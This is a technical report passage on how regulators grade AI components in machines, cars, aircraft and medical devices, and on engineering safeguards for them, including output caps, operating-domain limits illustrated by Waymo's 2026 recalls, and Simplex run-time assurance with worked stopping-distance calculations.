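Medical regulators use a scheme that comes closer to measuring *q*. It comes from ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models that support decisions about medical devices. The scheme determines model risk from two factors, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much weight the model's output carries in a decision compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. A higher model risk calls for stronger evidence that the model is credible.

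The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the same two ideas, influence and consequence, in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug regulation. In one of its examples, a model alone determines which patients need to stay in hospital for observation after taking a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injected drug, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch by other means. A wrong amount could still harm a patient, but the second check lowers the model's influence, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

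Decision consequence is much like severity in the military standard, and model influence corresponds to the control category. Unlike the control category, influence is a matter of degree, so each piece of independent evidence can lower it a little. It also depends on what people do with the output. If the factory stopped measuring its samples, the model's influence would rise even though the model had not changed. V&V 40 gives no formula for influence, and two assessors can reasonably disagree about it.

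The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how it shares work with a person. In EASA's 2024 concept paper, level 1 AI assists a pilot by improving what the pilot perceives (1A) or supporting a decision (1B). Level 2 AI works in a team with the pilot, who directs it (2A) or shares decisions with it (2B). Level 3 AI decides and acts on its own, and a person can override it at 3A but not at 3B. EASA's first formal proposals, opened for comment in November 2025, cover levels 1 and 2.

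EASA's levels depend only on who has authority. If the steering network were in an aircraft, adding a conventional monitor would not change the network's level, because the monitor is not a person. Engineers account for the severity of a failure separately, in the ordinary aviation safety assessment.

### When EU law treats AI as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI inside products into only two classes, high-risk and not high-risk. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or must itself be such a product. Second, that product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale.

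An AI system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Commission gives the example of a camera system that stops a robot when somebody enters its work area. An AI system is also a safety component if its malfunction would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. For example, a system that times the closing of lift doors may be intended only to move passengers efficiently, but it can still injure someone. The Commission treats lane assistance in a car the same way, since the system might steer into a collision.

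A non-AI backup does not change a component's purpose. An AI system that brakes a forklift for pedestrians is a safety component even if a conventional scanner also brakes it. A backup could matter for a component that qualifies as a safety component only because its failure is dangerous, such as the warehouse robot's navigation network. If the network fails and the scanner circuit stops the robot, the failure has arguably endangered nobody. But the definition does not specify whether to judge a failure with or without the other protections in place, and the lift and lane-assistance examples mention no other protections. The small network that switches off the scanner circuit for docking would qualify either way, because its failure disables the protection.

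For machines, the second condition often decides whether an AI component is high-risk. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that the EU's Machinery Regulation counts software as a possible safety component and pays special attention to "self-evolving" systems. The regulation requires outside assessment when a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. This rule does not apply to the warehouse robot's network, which only navigates, because the conventional scanner circuit performs the safety function. Unless some other rule requires an outside assessment, the network is not high-risk. Designers who leave safety to conventional parts can therefore avoid the high-risk rules because no outside assessment is required, even though nobody has judged the network harmless.

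### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended both the definition of a safety component and the timetable. AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is no longer a safety component. The next paragraph limits this exclusion by counting any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component. A provider therefore can't exclude the docking network by calling it a convenience feature. The exclusion mainly reassures providers of harmless features, such as a program that learns which shelves customers order from most.

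The high-risk rules for AI in products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules for the high-risk uses listed separately in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The new exclusions also apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. Providers may keep selling a model of AI system that was on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly. The European Parliament and Council do not say whether retraining a network counts as a significant change.

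For machinery, Article 6(1) still determines which AI is high-risk, but most of the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, describes the regulation as now the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

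Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The gap is real, but the move to the Machinery Regulation did not cause most of it, since the rules for products that remain directly under the Act, such as lifts, also do not take effect until August 2028. Machinery faces the particular risk that the Commission's new requirements will be weaker or late.

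Ståhl and Romani also fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude AI-supported braking. The current text does not exclude it, because the brake's purpose is to prevent a collision.

### Advice that people almost always follow

All these schemes have trouble grading a component that only advises but whose advice people nearly always take. For example, suppose that after a few months of good advice from the lane-change network, drivers change lanes whenever the arrow lights up and hardly look in their mirrors. The network has no connection to the steering, but if it lights the arrow when a motorcycle is alongside, the car will probably hit the motorcycle, just as it would if the network were steering.

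On a literal reading of the military standard, the network stays in category 4. The category for urgent displays covers information that an operator must act on to prevent an accident, such as a collision warning. The network's advice doesn't fit that category, because the driver would have been safe doing nothing and the advice prompts the dangerous move. A developer could therefore claim index 3 and skip the analysis of design and code, even though an error could be as deadly as one at index 1. EASA's levels have a similar weakness, because they put this kind of advice at level 1B whether pilots follow it half the time or every time.

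The ISO/IEC scheme is harder to exploit because advice that drivers act on affects safety and so cannot be at level D. If the network is Class III, labeling it "advisory" does not help the developer. But the scheme also blocks advice that a careful driver would check every time.

Under the EU AI Act, the network could be classified as high-risk if its malfunction would endanger people, even if the provider calls it user assistance. The provider could argue that the driver makes the decision. The Commission's lane-assistance example doesn't settle this, because that system steers the car itself. Even if the network were classified as high-risk, preventing harm would still depend partly on the driver, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI.

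Model influence fits this case best because it depends on the weight the advice carries in practice. An assessor may count the driver's mirrors as other evidence only if the driver uses them. The assessor also needs to know how often drivers follow wrong advice, because the overall rate at which they follow advice doesn't show whether they catch the errors. Suppose the network gives 1,000 pieces of advice, ten of them dangerously wrong, and drivers follow 990. If the ten they rejected were the wrong ones, *q* is 0 and the drivers are a perfect safeguard. If they rejected ten good ones and followed all the wrong advice, *q* is 1, apart from lucky escapes, and the network is in effect steering. Until the makers have measured how often drivers follow wrong advice, the cautious choice is to grade the network as if it controlled the wheel.

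## Localisation: confining what an AI component can affect

If the makers of the lane-change network cannot find out how often drivers follow its wrong advice, they can limit when it gives advice. For example, they might enable the arrow only below 50 km/h, where a wrong lane change is less likely to kill someone.

Localisation limits in advance what an AI component can affect. Unlike an override, which must detect a problem before it can act and sometimes fails to, localisation works without detecting anything. For example, a gearbox that cannot drive a warehouse robot faster than walking pace protects people equally well whether the network's output is right or wrong.

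Localisation and override are hard to tell apart when the limit is electronic. A circuit that caps every speed command at 1 metre per second changes the network's output during operation, as an override would, but it counts as localisation because the limit stays the same whatever is happening around the robot. A filter that lowers the limit when a person is near is an override, because it has to measure the distance to that person correctly.

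Designers can limit an AI component's function, computing resources, output, ability to change and operating domain. Most products combine several of these limits.

### Letting the AI optimise while conventional parts protect

The oldest arrangement is to give the AI a job in which mistakes cost money, and leave protection to conventional parts. In 2018, Google put an AI system in control of cooling at several data centres. According to *Safety-first AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control*, a post by Google and its AI company DeepMind, the AI reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and picks the settings it predicts will use the least energy. The building's own control system checks those settings against limits the operators chose, and conventional rules take over if the AI stops controlling the cooling. A poor choice within the limits would usually mean a larger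 electricity bill. The AI was saving about 30% of the cooling energy on average.

The warehouse robot's makers could divide the work in the same way. A network could decide which shelf to fetch next and which aisle to take, while conventional software steered the robot and the scanner circuit braked it. Most of the network's errors would then cause only delays, so *a*, the number of dangerous AI errors per year, would be lower.

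Separation alone would not qualify an optimiser for ISO/IEC's usage level D if it saves energy by running a plant close to its temperature limit, because this makes the conventional trip act more often. Separation also requires that the protective parts not depend on the AI for computing time or information.

### Keeping the AI from disturbing other software

Two programs that share a computer can disrupt each other without exchanging any results. The network's program might overwrite memory that the emergency brake uses, or get stuck in a loop and use up processor time. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, defines freedom from interference as the absence of failures that spread from one part to another and could break a safety requirement. It groups the causes of these failures under memory, timing and the exchange of information.

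Engineers prevent the first two with partitions. A hypervisor, or an operating system built for the purpose, gives each program its own region of memory, and the processor's hardware blocks the program from writing outside it. A fixed timetable divides the processor's time among the programs. Suppose the timetable repeats every 100 milliseconds, with 70 for the robot's network, 20 for the brake software and the last 10 unassigned. If the network gets stuck, the hypervisor cuts it off after its 70 milliseconds, and the brake software runs on time.

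The brake software may have to wait up to 80 milliseconds for its turn, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 12 centimetres in that time. The designers can add a fixed 12 centimetres to the stopping distance, because nothing the network does can lengthen the wait. The Boeing 787's central computers share processors in this way among programs from many suppliers, following the avionics standard ARINC 653.

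Partitions are harder to enforce on chips with several processor cores. Each core may run its own program, but the cores usually share a connection to the main memory. Neural networks move a lot of data, so a network on one core can slow down the brake software on another without accessing its memory or running in its time slot. Aviation regulators call this kind of shared connection an interference channel, and expect manufacturers to find such channels and show that their effects are tolerable. A designer can cap each core's memory traffic, or avoid the problem by putting the safety function on its own chip.

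### Following the data into the safety function

Even a separate chip cannot protect a safety function from a network's wrong answers if the function uses those answers. Suppose a camera network runs in a perfect partition and sends the emergency brake a list of the objects ahead. If the network fails to recognise a person in a dark coat, it sends an empty list. The list arrives on time and uncorrupted, and the brake software, working as designed, does not brake.

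The usual defences against bad communication don't help, because they detect messages that are late, lost, repeated or altered on the way. A checksum (a number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect changes) can confirm that the list arrived as the network sent it, but not that the aisle is empty. Isolating the docking network's computer wouldn't stop that network from switching off the brakes by mistake either.

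Engineers can test a claimed separation by tracing every input to the brake back to its source. Some connections are easy to overlook. The scanner circuit may calculate its stopping distance from a speed estimate that a neural network has smoothed, or load its detection zones from a map that a neural network generated last month. If the trace reaches a trained model, that model is part of the safety function, and its makers need evidence that it is reliable enough for that role.

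Designers who want a network's help with braking can let it request a stop but never prevent one. Suppose the scanner misses one person in 1,000 and the network independently misses one in 50. If the robot brakes only when both report a person, then either miss is enough to cause a failure, and the chance of not braking is

0.001 + 0.02 − (0.001 × 0.02) ≈ 0.021,

which is 21 times worse than the scanner alone. If the robot brakes when either reports a person, the chance is at most 0.001, however bad the network is and whether or not the two tend to miss the same people. The network's false alarms now stop the robot too, which raises *f*, the number of unneeded interventions. That may be a serious cost, but it is the only harm that the network's reports can add.

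### Capping what the AI can command

When the AI has to control the dangerous equipment directly, as the robot's navigation network does, designers can limit the commands it can give. A speed cap is very effective because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and half a metre from 1 metre per second.

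A rate limit caps how fast a command may change, which gives a person or another system time to respond. openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, uses a neural network to steer ordinary cars. A separate microcontroller between the network's computer and the car blocks steering commands that are too strong or change too quickly. These limits are meant to let the driver take over before the car has moved far.

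Designers can also limit the AI to a short list of permitted actions. In a Utah pilot that *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in October 2026, for example, an AI can prescribe only certain topical acne treatments.

A limit can be too loose to help. UN Regulation 79, which governs steering in many countries, caps the sideways acceleration that a lane-keeping system may cause at 3 metres per second squared. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If the system applied the full permitted acceleration at once on a straight road, the car would start to leave its lane after

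t = √(2 × 0.85 / 3) ≈ 0.75 seconds.

Few distracted drivers would react in time. Other rules limit how suddenly the acceleration may build up, which gives the driver another fraction of a second. The makers therefore have to base the cap on what the driver can still correct, and a cap chosen for passengers' comfort or to allow sharp bends may be too high.

### MCAS and the danger of repeated commands

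The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX was conventional software, not AI, but it is a well-documented case of a system that killed people even though its output was capped. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) seemed too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing expanded the authority of MCAS, according to official investigations including the Indonesian transport safety committee's 2019 final report on Lion Air Flight 610 and the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing first intended MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres, and each activation could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the load on the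 aircraft from the manoeuvre were high. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation and dropped the load condition. A single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger a movement about four times as large, although the aircraft carried two such sensors.

MCAS could also act repeatedly. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back using the electric switches on their control columns, MCAS waited five seconds, then moved it again if the sensor still showed a high angle. On the Lion Air flight, in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high throughout, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. A second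 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading triggered MCAS, and 157 people died.

The software never exceeded its limit of 2.5 degrees per activation. To see why that limit did not protect the aircraft, let *c* be the movement in each activation and *u* the part of it that the pilots undo. After *n* activations, the stabiliser has moved by

n(c − u).

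Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would undo each activation completely, so the total would be zero for any *n*. If they undo only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, the total after ten activations is 5 degrees, twice the supposed limit. With the original 0.6 degrees per activation, the same 2-degree correction would have been more than enough.

A component's authority therefore needs a limit over time as well as per command, and the limit over time should be no greater than what the rest of the system can undo. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required both before it let the 737 MAX fly again. According to its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS may now activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it may never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot counter it with the control column alone. These two changes are localisation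 because they limit MCAS even when the sensors are wrong. A third change disables MCAS when the two sensors disagree by 5.5 degrees or more, so it depends on detecting an error.

OpenAPS, a home-built system that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, also limits how much it can do over time. It restricts the total insulin still active in the body, because a series of small doses can be as dangerous as one large dose. Each change it makes to the pump's rate expires after about half an hour, so the pump returns to its normal rate if the system fails. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent would be a limit on how often it may restart after an emergency stop. Without that limit, a network that moves the robot 10 centimetres towards a trapped worker at each restart would move it a metre in ten restarts.

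### Freezing the model

All of these limits depend on evidence about a particular version of the AI, including how often it makes demands on the protective functions. Makers can keep that evidence valid by freezing the model, so that its parameters don't change in service. The product may still record data for later training, but the makers test each new version before putting it into use.

IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes how the makers locked the software before testing it on 900 patients. The system found 87% of the people with more than mild disease. Because the software could not learn from patients after the trial, a clinic using the same version with the same camera had reason to expect a similar result.

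IET wants manufacturers to control changes to the hardware, data, operating system and third-party code as well as the model. A new camera with slightly different colours can change a network's output even when the network itself is unchanged. A frozen network may also get steadily worse as its surroundings change, for example as a warehouse fills with equipment that was not in its training images.

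It also delays improvements. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, updates its software often, and its record shows both the benefits and the drawbacks. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo's vehicles and software have kept changing, so the system on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

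### Waymo and the limits of an operating domain

Waymo also relies on restricting where and when its cars drive. Car makers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. California builds this idea into law, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) refers to driving without human monitoring within a prescribed domain when it defines an autonomous vehicle. The DMV must approve a permit before anyone deploys such vehicles on public roads, and it has a separate application for changing the permitted conditions. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the DMV approved a larger domain on 21 November 2025, which added San Diego and Sacramento, among other places. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California the same month.

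The main advantage of a domain limit is that it can be imposed quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo had no software fix ready, but that same day it changed its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It could do this without retraining a model or showing that a new one was better than the old one.

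Freeway construction zones were much harder. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first 13 incidents, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars passed signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
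| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, sent out new software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Cars were involved in 11 closed-lane incidents | California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide |

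(Sataua puts the return of freeway rides after the May incidents in late July. Both dates may be right if passengers came back later than the cars.)

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a Waymo trying to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The incident contributed to the freeway ban, though it did not involve construction. The DMV's main concern, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, was that Waymos kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

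Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, and its overall crash record is good, but neither fact contradicts the DMV. The DMV only needed to show that this error kept happening where it could easily kill someone, not that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers overall. Construction zones have people on foot beside fast traffic, but they make up so little of the cars' driving that an average over 270 million miles is a poor measure of the danger there.

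Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways removed the exposure immediately, and the company still gave more than half a million rides a week on other streets. The weaker restriction, which allowed the cars on freeways but expected them to stay out of closed lanes, failed in April, in May and again in the autumn, despite new software in between.

### How a product knows that it has left its domain

The difference arises because a car can use a map and its own position to check whether it is on a freeway. Conventional software can therefore refuse any route that includes a freeway, without relying on the neural networks' interpretation of the road ahead. A lane closure, however, may last only one night. Unless somebody has entered it in the map, the car has to rely on the AI to recognise cones and signs as it approaches them.

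Such a limit is no longer localisation, because it works only if the AI detects the boundary. It therefore has a chance of failure, like *q* for an override. If a fleet meets 10,000 closures and fails to recognise one in 1,000, its cars will enter about ten of them. Waymo's July filing doesn't give the number of closures that its cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate the actual rate from it. Even a very good recognition system might allow ten entries if the fleet meets enough closures, and each entry would still put workers in danger.

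A product can also fail after it recognises a danger. Waymo attributed the May incidents to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. In the flood, the car recognised the danger but responded too weakly. A product therefore has to detect that it is leaving its domain, prioritise this over its other goals, and have a safe action to take. For a car among cones at freeway speed, that may mean slowing down and looking for an exit. Waymo's June software included slowing when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

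Information from outside the car can put some of these boundaries back on the map. The Phoenix closures were all planned, and Waymo responded by changing its operations to identify planned zones better. California now lets emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary around an area, which the company's fleet must leave or avoid within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This is more useful for a fire that will burn for hours than for a sudden hazard on a freeway, where a car at 100 km/h travels more than 3 kilometres in two minutes.

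Restricting where a vehicle drives cannot exclude every hazard. On the day Waymo recalled its 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes, it issued another recall because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. A police officer may direct traffic on any street, so Waymo could not have avoided such encounters without taking its cars off the road. Rivers reports that Waymo had corrected the fault with software before it filed the recall.

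Where a danger occurs mainly on one kind of road, the makers can exclude that kind of road entirely, as Waymo did with freeways in May while it prepared new software. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator, describes that restriction as an interim measure. The restriction rules out every freeway trip to avoid the few that would meet a closure. Sataua reports that California will lift its bar once Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. To return to freeways, Waymo therefore has to produce evidence about the AI itself, which it did not need while it kept its cars off them.

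## Switching from the AI to a trusted backup controller

An AI component can make a dangerous mistake even inside its operating domain and within every limit on its output. A car barred from freeways, for example, can still make errors on the streets where it is allowed to drive. Something then has to intervene while the product is running. Run-time assurance does this with a trusted monitor and a trusted response, which keep the product safe whatever the untrusted component does. The most direct response is to switch control from the AI to another controller.

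### How the Simplex architecture works

Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s to try out new control software on working equipment without endangering it. Engineers now use the same design with neural networks.

The AI controller normally runs the product, and nobody has to show that it is safe. The backup controller is simpler and less capable, but engineers have verified it. A monitor tracks the product's state, such as its position and speed, and selects which controller to use. A switch then connects that controller to the motors and brakes.

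In the warehouse robot, the cycle might repeat ten times a second. The scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, and wheel sensors measure the robot's speed. The network proposes a steering and speed command. The backup controller can only brake in a straight line until the robot stops. The monitor works out whether braking would still prevent a collision if the network kept control until the next check. If it would, the switch lets the network's command through. Otherwise, the robot brakes. The scanner circuit described earlier is a simple version of this design, in which the backup only cuts the drive power.

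A monitor can also watch the AI's commands instead of their effects. But Winther and Fredriksen point out that many products change state slowly enough for the monitor to wait and see what effect the commands have. Waiting gives the AI the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment.

The monitor's calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* explains. This is a big advantage over testing the network itself, which has to start again after retraining. The same article warns that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. After retraining, the backup may well have to take over more often.

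### The states from which the backup can recover

A product that hasn't broken a safety rule yet may already be certain to break one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver or controller could stop it in time. If it were travelling at one mile an hour, they still could.

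The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the product safe from then on. It depends on both the backup and the surroundings. Better brakes enlarge the robot's recoverable set, and a wet floor or a heavier load shrinks it. A backup that can steer around obstacles as well as brake might have a larger recoverable set, but would be harder to verify.

The monitor must switch to the backup before the AI's next command could take the product outside this set. Once the product is outside, switching may not help.

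Engineers usually have to estimate the recoverable set. If the estimate is too small, the monitor sometimes takes control from the AI unnecessarily, which raises *f*, the number of unneeded interventions. If it is too large, the monitor sometimes switches too late, which raises *q*, the chance that the protection fails to stop a dangerous error.

### How early the warehouse robot must switch

For a robot that recovers by braking, the recoverable set comes down to a distance. Let *v* be the robot's speed, *b* its braking deceleration, *d* the delay before the brakes act, *e* the largest error in the distance measurement and *T* the time between checks. The monitor must switch when the measured distance to the obstacle falls to

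v²/(2b) + vd + e + vT.

Suppose the brakes reduce the speed by 2 metres per second every second, the delay is 0.1 seconds, the scanner can be wrong by 0.1 metres, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds.

| Part of the switching distance | At 2 m/s | At 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Travel before the brakes act | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Error in the measured distance | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
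| Travel between two checks | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Total | 1.5 m | 4.9 m |

If the obstacle is 1.51 metres away at one check, the monitor leaves the network in control, and the robot is 0.2 metres closer by the next check.

These figures assume that the robot keeps a constant speed until the brakes act, but an untrusted network might accelerate. If the robot can accelerate as quickly as it can brake, one travelling at 2 metres per second could reach 2.4 in the 0.2 seconds before braking starts. It would cover 0.44 metres before braking and another 1.44 while braking, so with the scanner's error the monitor should switch at about 2 metres, not 1.5. A conventional speed cap of 2 metres per second would make 1.5 metres safe again, so localisation can make it easier for an override to keep the robot safe.

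They also assume that the obstacle stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot may take to stop, which brings the switching distance to 3.3 metres.

A monitor that always braked at 3.3 metres would stop the robot constantly in a busy aisle. It would stop the robot less often if it calculated the distance from the current speed. At half a metre per second, the distance for a stationary obstacle is about 0.26 metres, so the robot could approach a packing station without triggering its brakes. The makers might then not need the second network that switches off the scanner circuit for docking.

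### Proving that the backup will be in time

Winther and Fredriksen want three claims proved for a product without a separate safety function, and all three apply directly to Simplex: the monitor hands over to the backup in time, the backup can keep the product safe from that point, and neither the AI nor the monitor can make the backup fail. They consider the last claim routine, if not trivial, because engineers make the same argument for ordinary safety functions. For the other two, they point to existing control theory, including barrier functions, which put a mathematical boundary around the safe states.

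Researchers at NASA have turned the first two claims into a theorem. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, use a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They write S for the safety property that must always hold, M for the condition under which the AI may stay in control, and G for a condition under which the backup can cope. To show that S always holds, an engineer has to prove that

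1. at the start, S holds, and so does M or G;
2. from any safe state, S continues to hold however the AI behaves between checks, and M or G still holds afterwards;
3. from any state in which G holds, the backup maintains S for as long as it runs.

For the robot moving at a constant 2 metres per second, S means that it has not hit anything, M means that the measured distance is more than 1.5 metres, and G means that the true distance is at least 1.2 metres, the distance the backup needs to stop the robot. If the scanner measures just over 1.5 metres, the true distance is at least 1.4 metres, and after the robot travels another 0.2 metres it is still at least 1.2 metres. The second condition therefore holds, and so does the third if the brakes work as assumed.

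Slagel and colleagues treat the AI as a black box and assume only such things as a maximum speed. One of their examples has two drones flying head-on towards each other in a narrow corridor between buildings. The drone under control cannot just stop, so its backup moves it sideways. They require the drones to remain more than D apart in at least one direction. Moving sideways by D with acceleration A takes √(2D/A) seconds, during which each drone may approach at up to V. With a time τ between checks, the backup must therefore take over when the gap falls to

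D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

With D at 10 metres, V at 10 metres per second, A at 5 metres per second squared and a check every half second, the gap is 60 metres. Checking every tenth of a second reduces it to 52 metres. The proof doesn't cover a second drone that swerves in the same direction, because the second drone flies straight ahead in the model.

Formal proof can also reveal requirements the designers did not know about. In another example, one drone follows another and slows down if it gets too close. While attempting the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that this works only if the time between checks is no longer than the follower takes to slow from its highest to its lowest permitted speed.

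The theorem doesn't establish Winther and Fredriksen's third claim, because it assumes the backup runs as written. It can't rule out the neural network crashing the computer it shares with the backup. Engineers have to prevent that with partitions or separate hardware.

### ASTM F3269 and the return of control

The aviation standard for this kind of design is ASTM F3269. Its first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems generally. Under the standard, a maker can use run-time assurance instead of showing before flight that a complex function is safe. The complex function may be a neural network or any other software too complicated to verify. The maker surrounds it with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, and needs conventional evidence for those parts and for the data they receive. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*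 (Brat and Pai, 2023) gives NASA's own preliminary recommendations.

In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, gave an early demonstration of the standard's 2017 edition. They used a Boeing neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft, the same task that Asaadi and colleagues studied. They added several kinds of monitor and used formal methods to generate some of the most critical trusted software. The aircraft stayed safe even when the network was defective.

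After the backup has taken over, the designers must decide when the AI may have control again. Suppose the robot's monitor returned control as soon as the distance rose above 1.5 metres. The AI might drive forward and trigger the backup again a tenth of a second later, and the robot would jerk as control switched back and forth. Switching rapidly between two controllers can make a product unstable even when each is stable by itself. The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the AI than for removing it, for example by removing control below 1.5 metres but returning it only above 2.5.

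For this case, Slagel and colleagues add a condition to their theorem that M must hold whenever the backup gives up control, so that the AI never takes over in a state where it would have to be removed at once. In the two-drone example, the AI gets control back when the other drone is more than D behind. A further rule lets engineers prove that the backup can bring the product back to a state where M holds. However, this shows only that some possible run reaches such a state, so a product could satisfy the rule and still sometimes be stuck with its backup.

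Returning control to the AI automatically also assumes that the cause of the problem has gone. If the network steered towards a worker because it does not recognise people in dark coats, it will do so again after every return. Automatic return is therefore better suited to outside disturbances, such as a gust of wind, than to errors that the AI will repeat. If a warehouse robot has just stopped short of a person, it makes more sense to have someone check what happened before the AI regains control.

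### Experiments on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tried both ways of returning control on real machines. In each, a hypervisor kept the neural network in one partition and the monitor and backup in another. (Three of the seven authors have jobs or board seats at the company that makes the hypervisor.)

The first machine was a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright, like a broom on a hand. A small neural network did the balancing, after training in simulation. The backup was a standard linear controller. Nesti and colleagues could not calculate its recoverable set exactly, so they fitted the largest ellipsoid they could inside it. If *x* lists the pendulum's two angles and two speeds of rotation, the ellipsoid consists of the states where

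xᵀPx < 1,

with P a matrix of fixed numbers that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The value of xᵀPx is an index of instability, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back only when it had fallen below 0.1. The monitor also handed over if the network's answer arrived late.

When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards falling over. The monitor switched control to the backup, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control. Nesti and colleagues show this with a recorded example but give no success rate over repeated pushes.

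Nesti and colleagues also left out part of the switching rule. Strictly, the monitor should predict where the next command will take the pendulum, because a single bad command could take it out of the recoverable set. The computer had little time for this. Over 10,000 cycles, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. They relied instead on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable set. They checked its boundary in simulation, changing the pendulum's physical properties by 5%, and found no state there that the backup could not recover. No command put the real pendulum in an unrecoverable state either, but they advise other designers to allow for the possibility.

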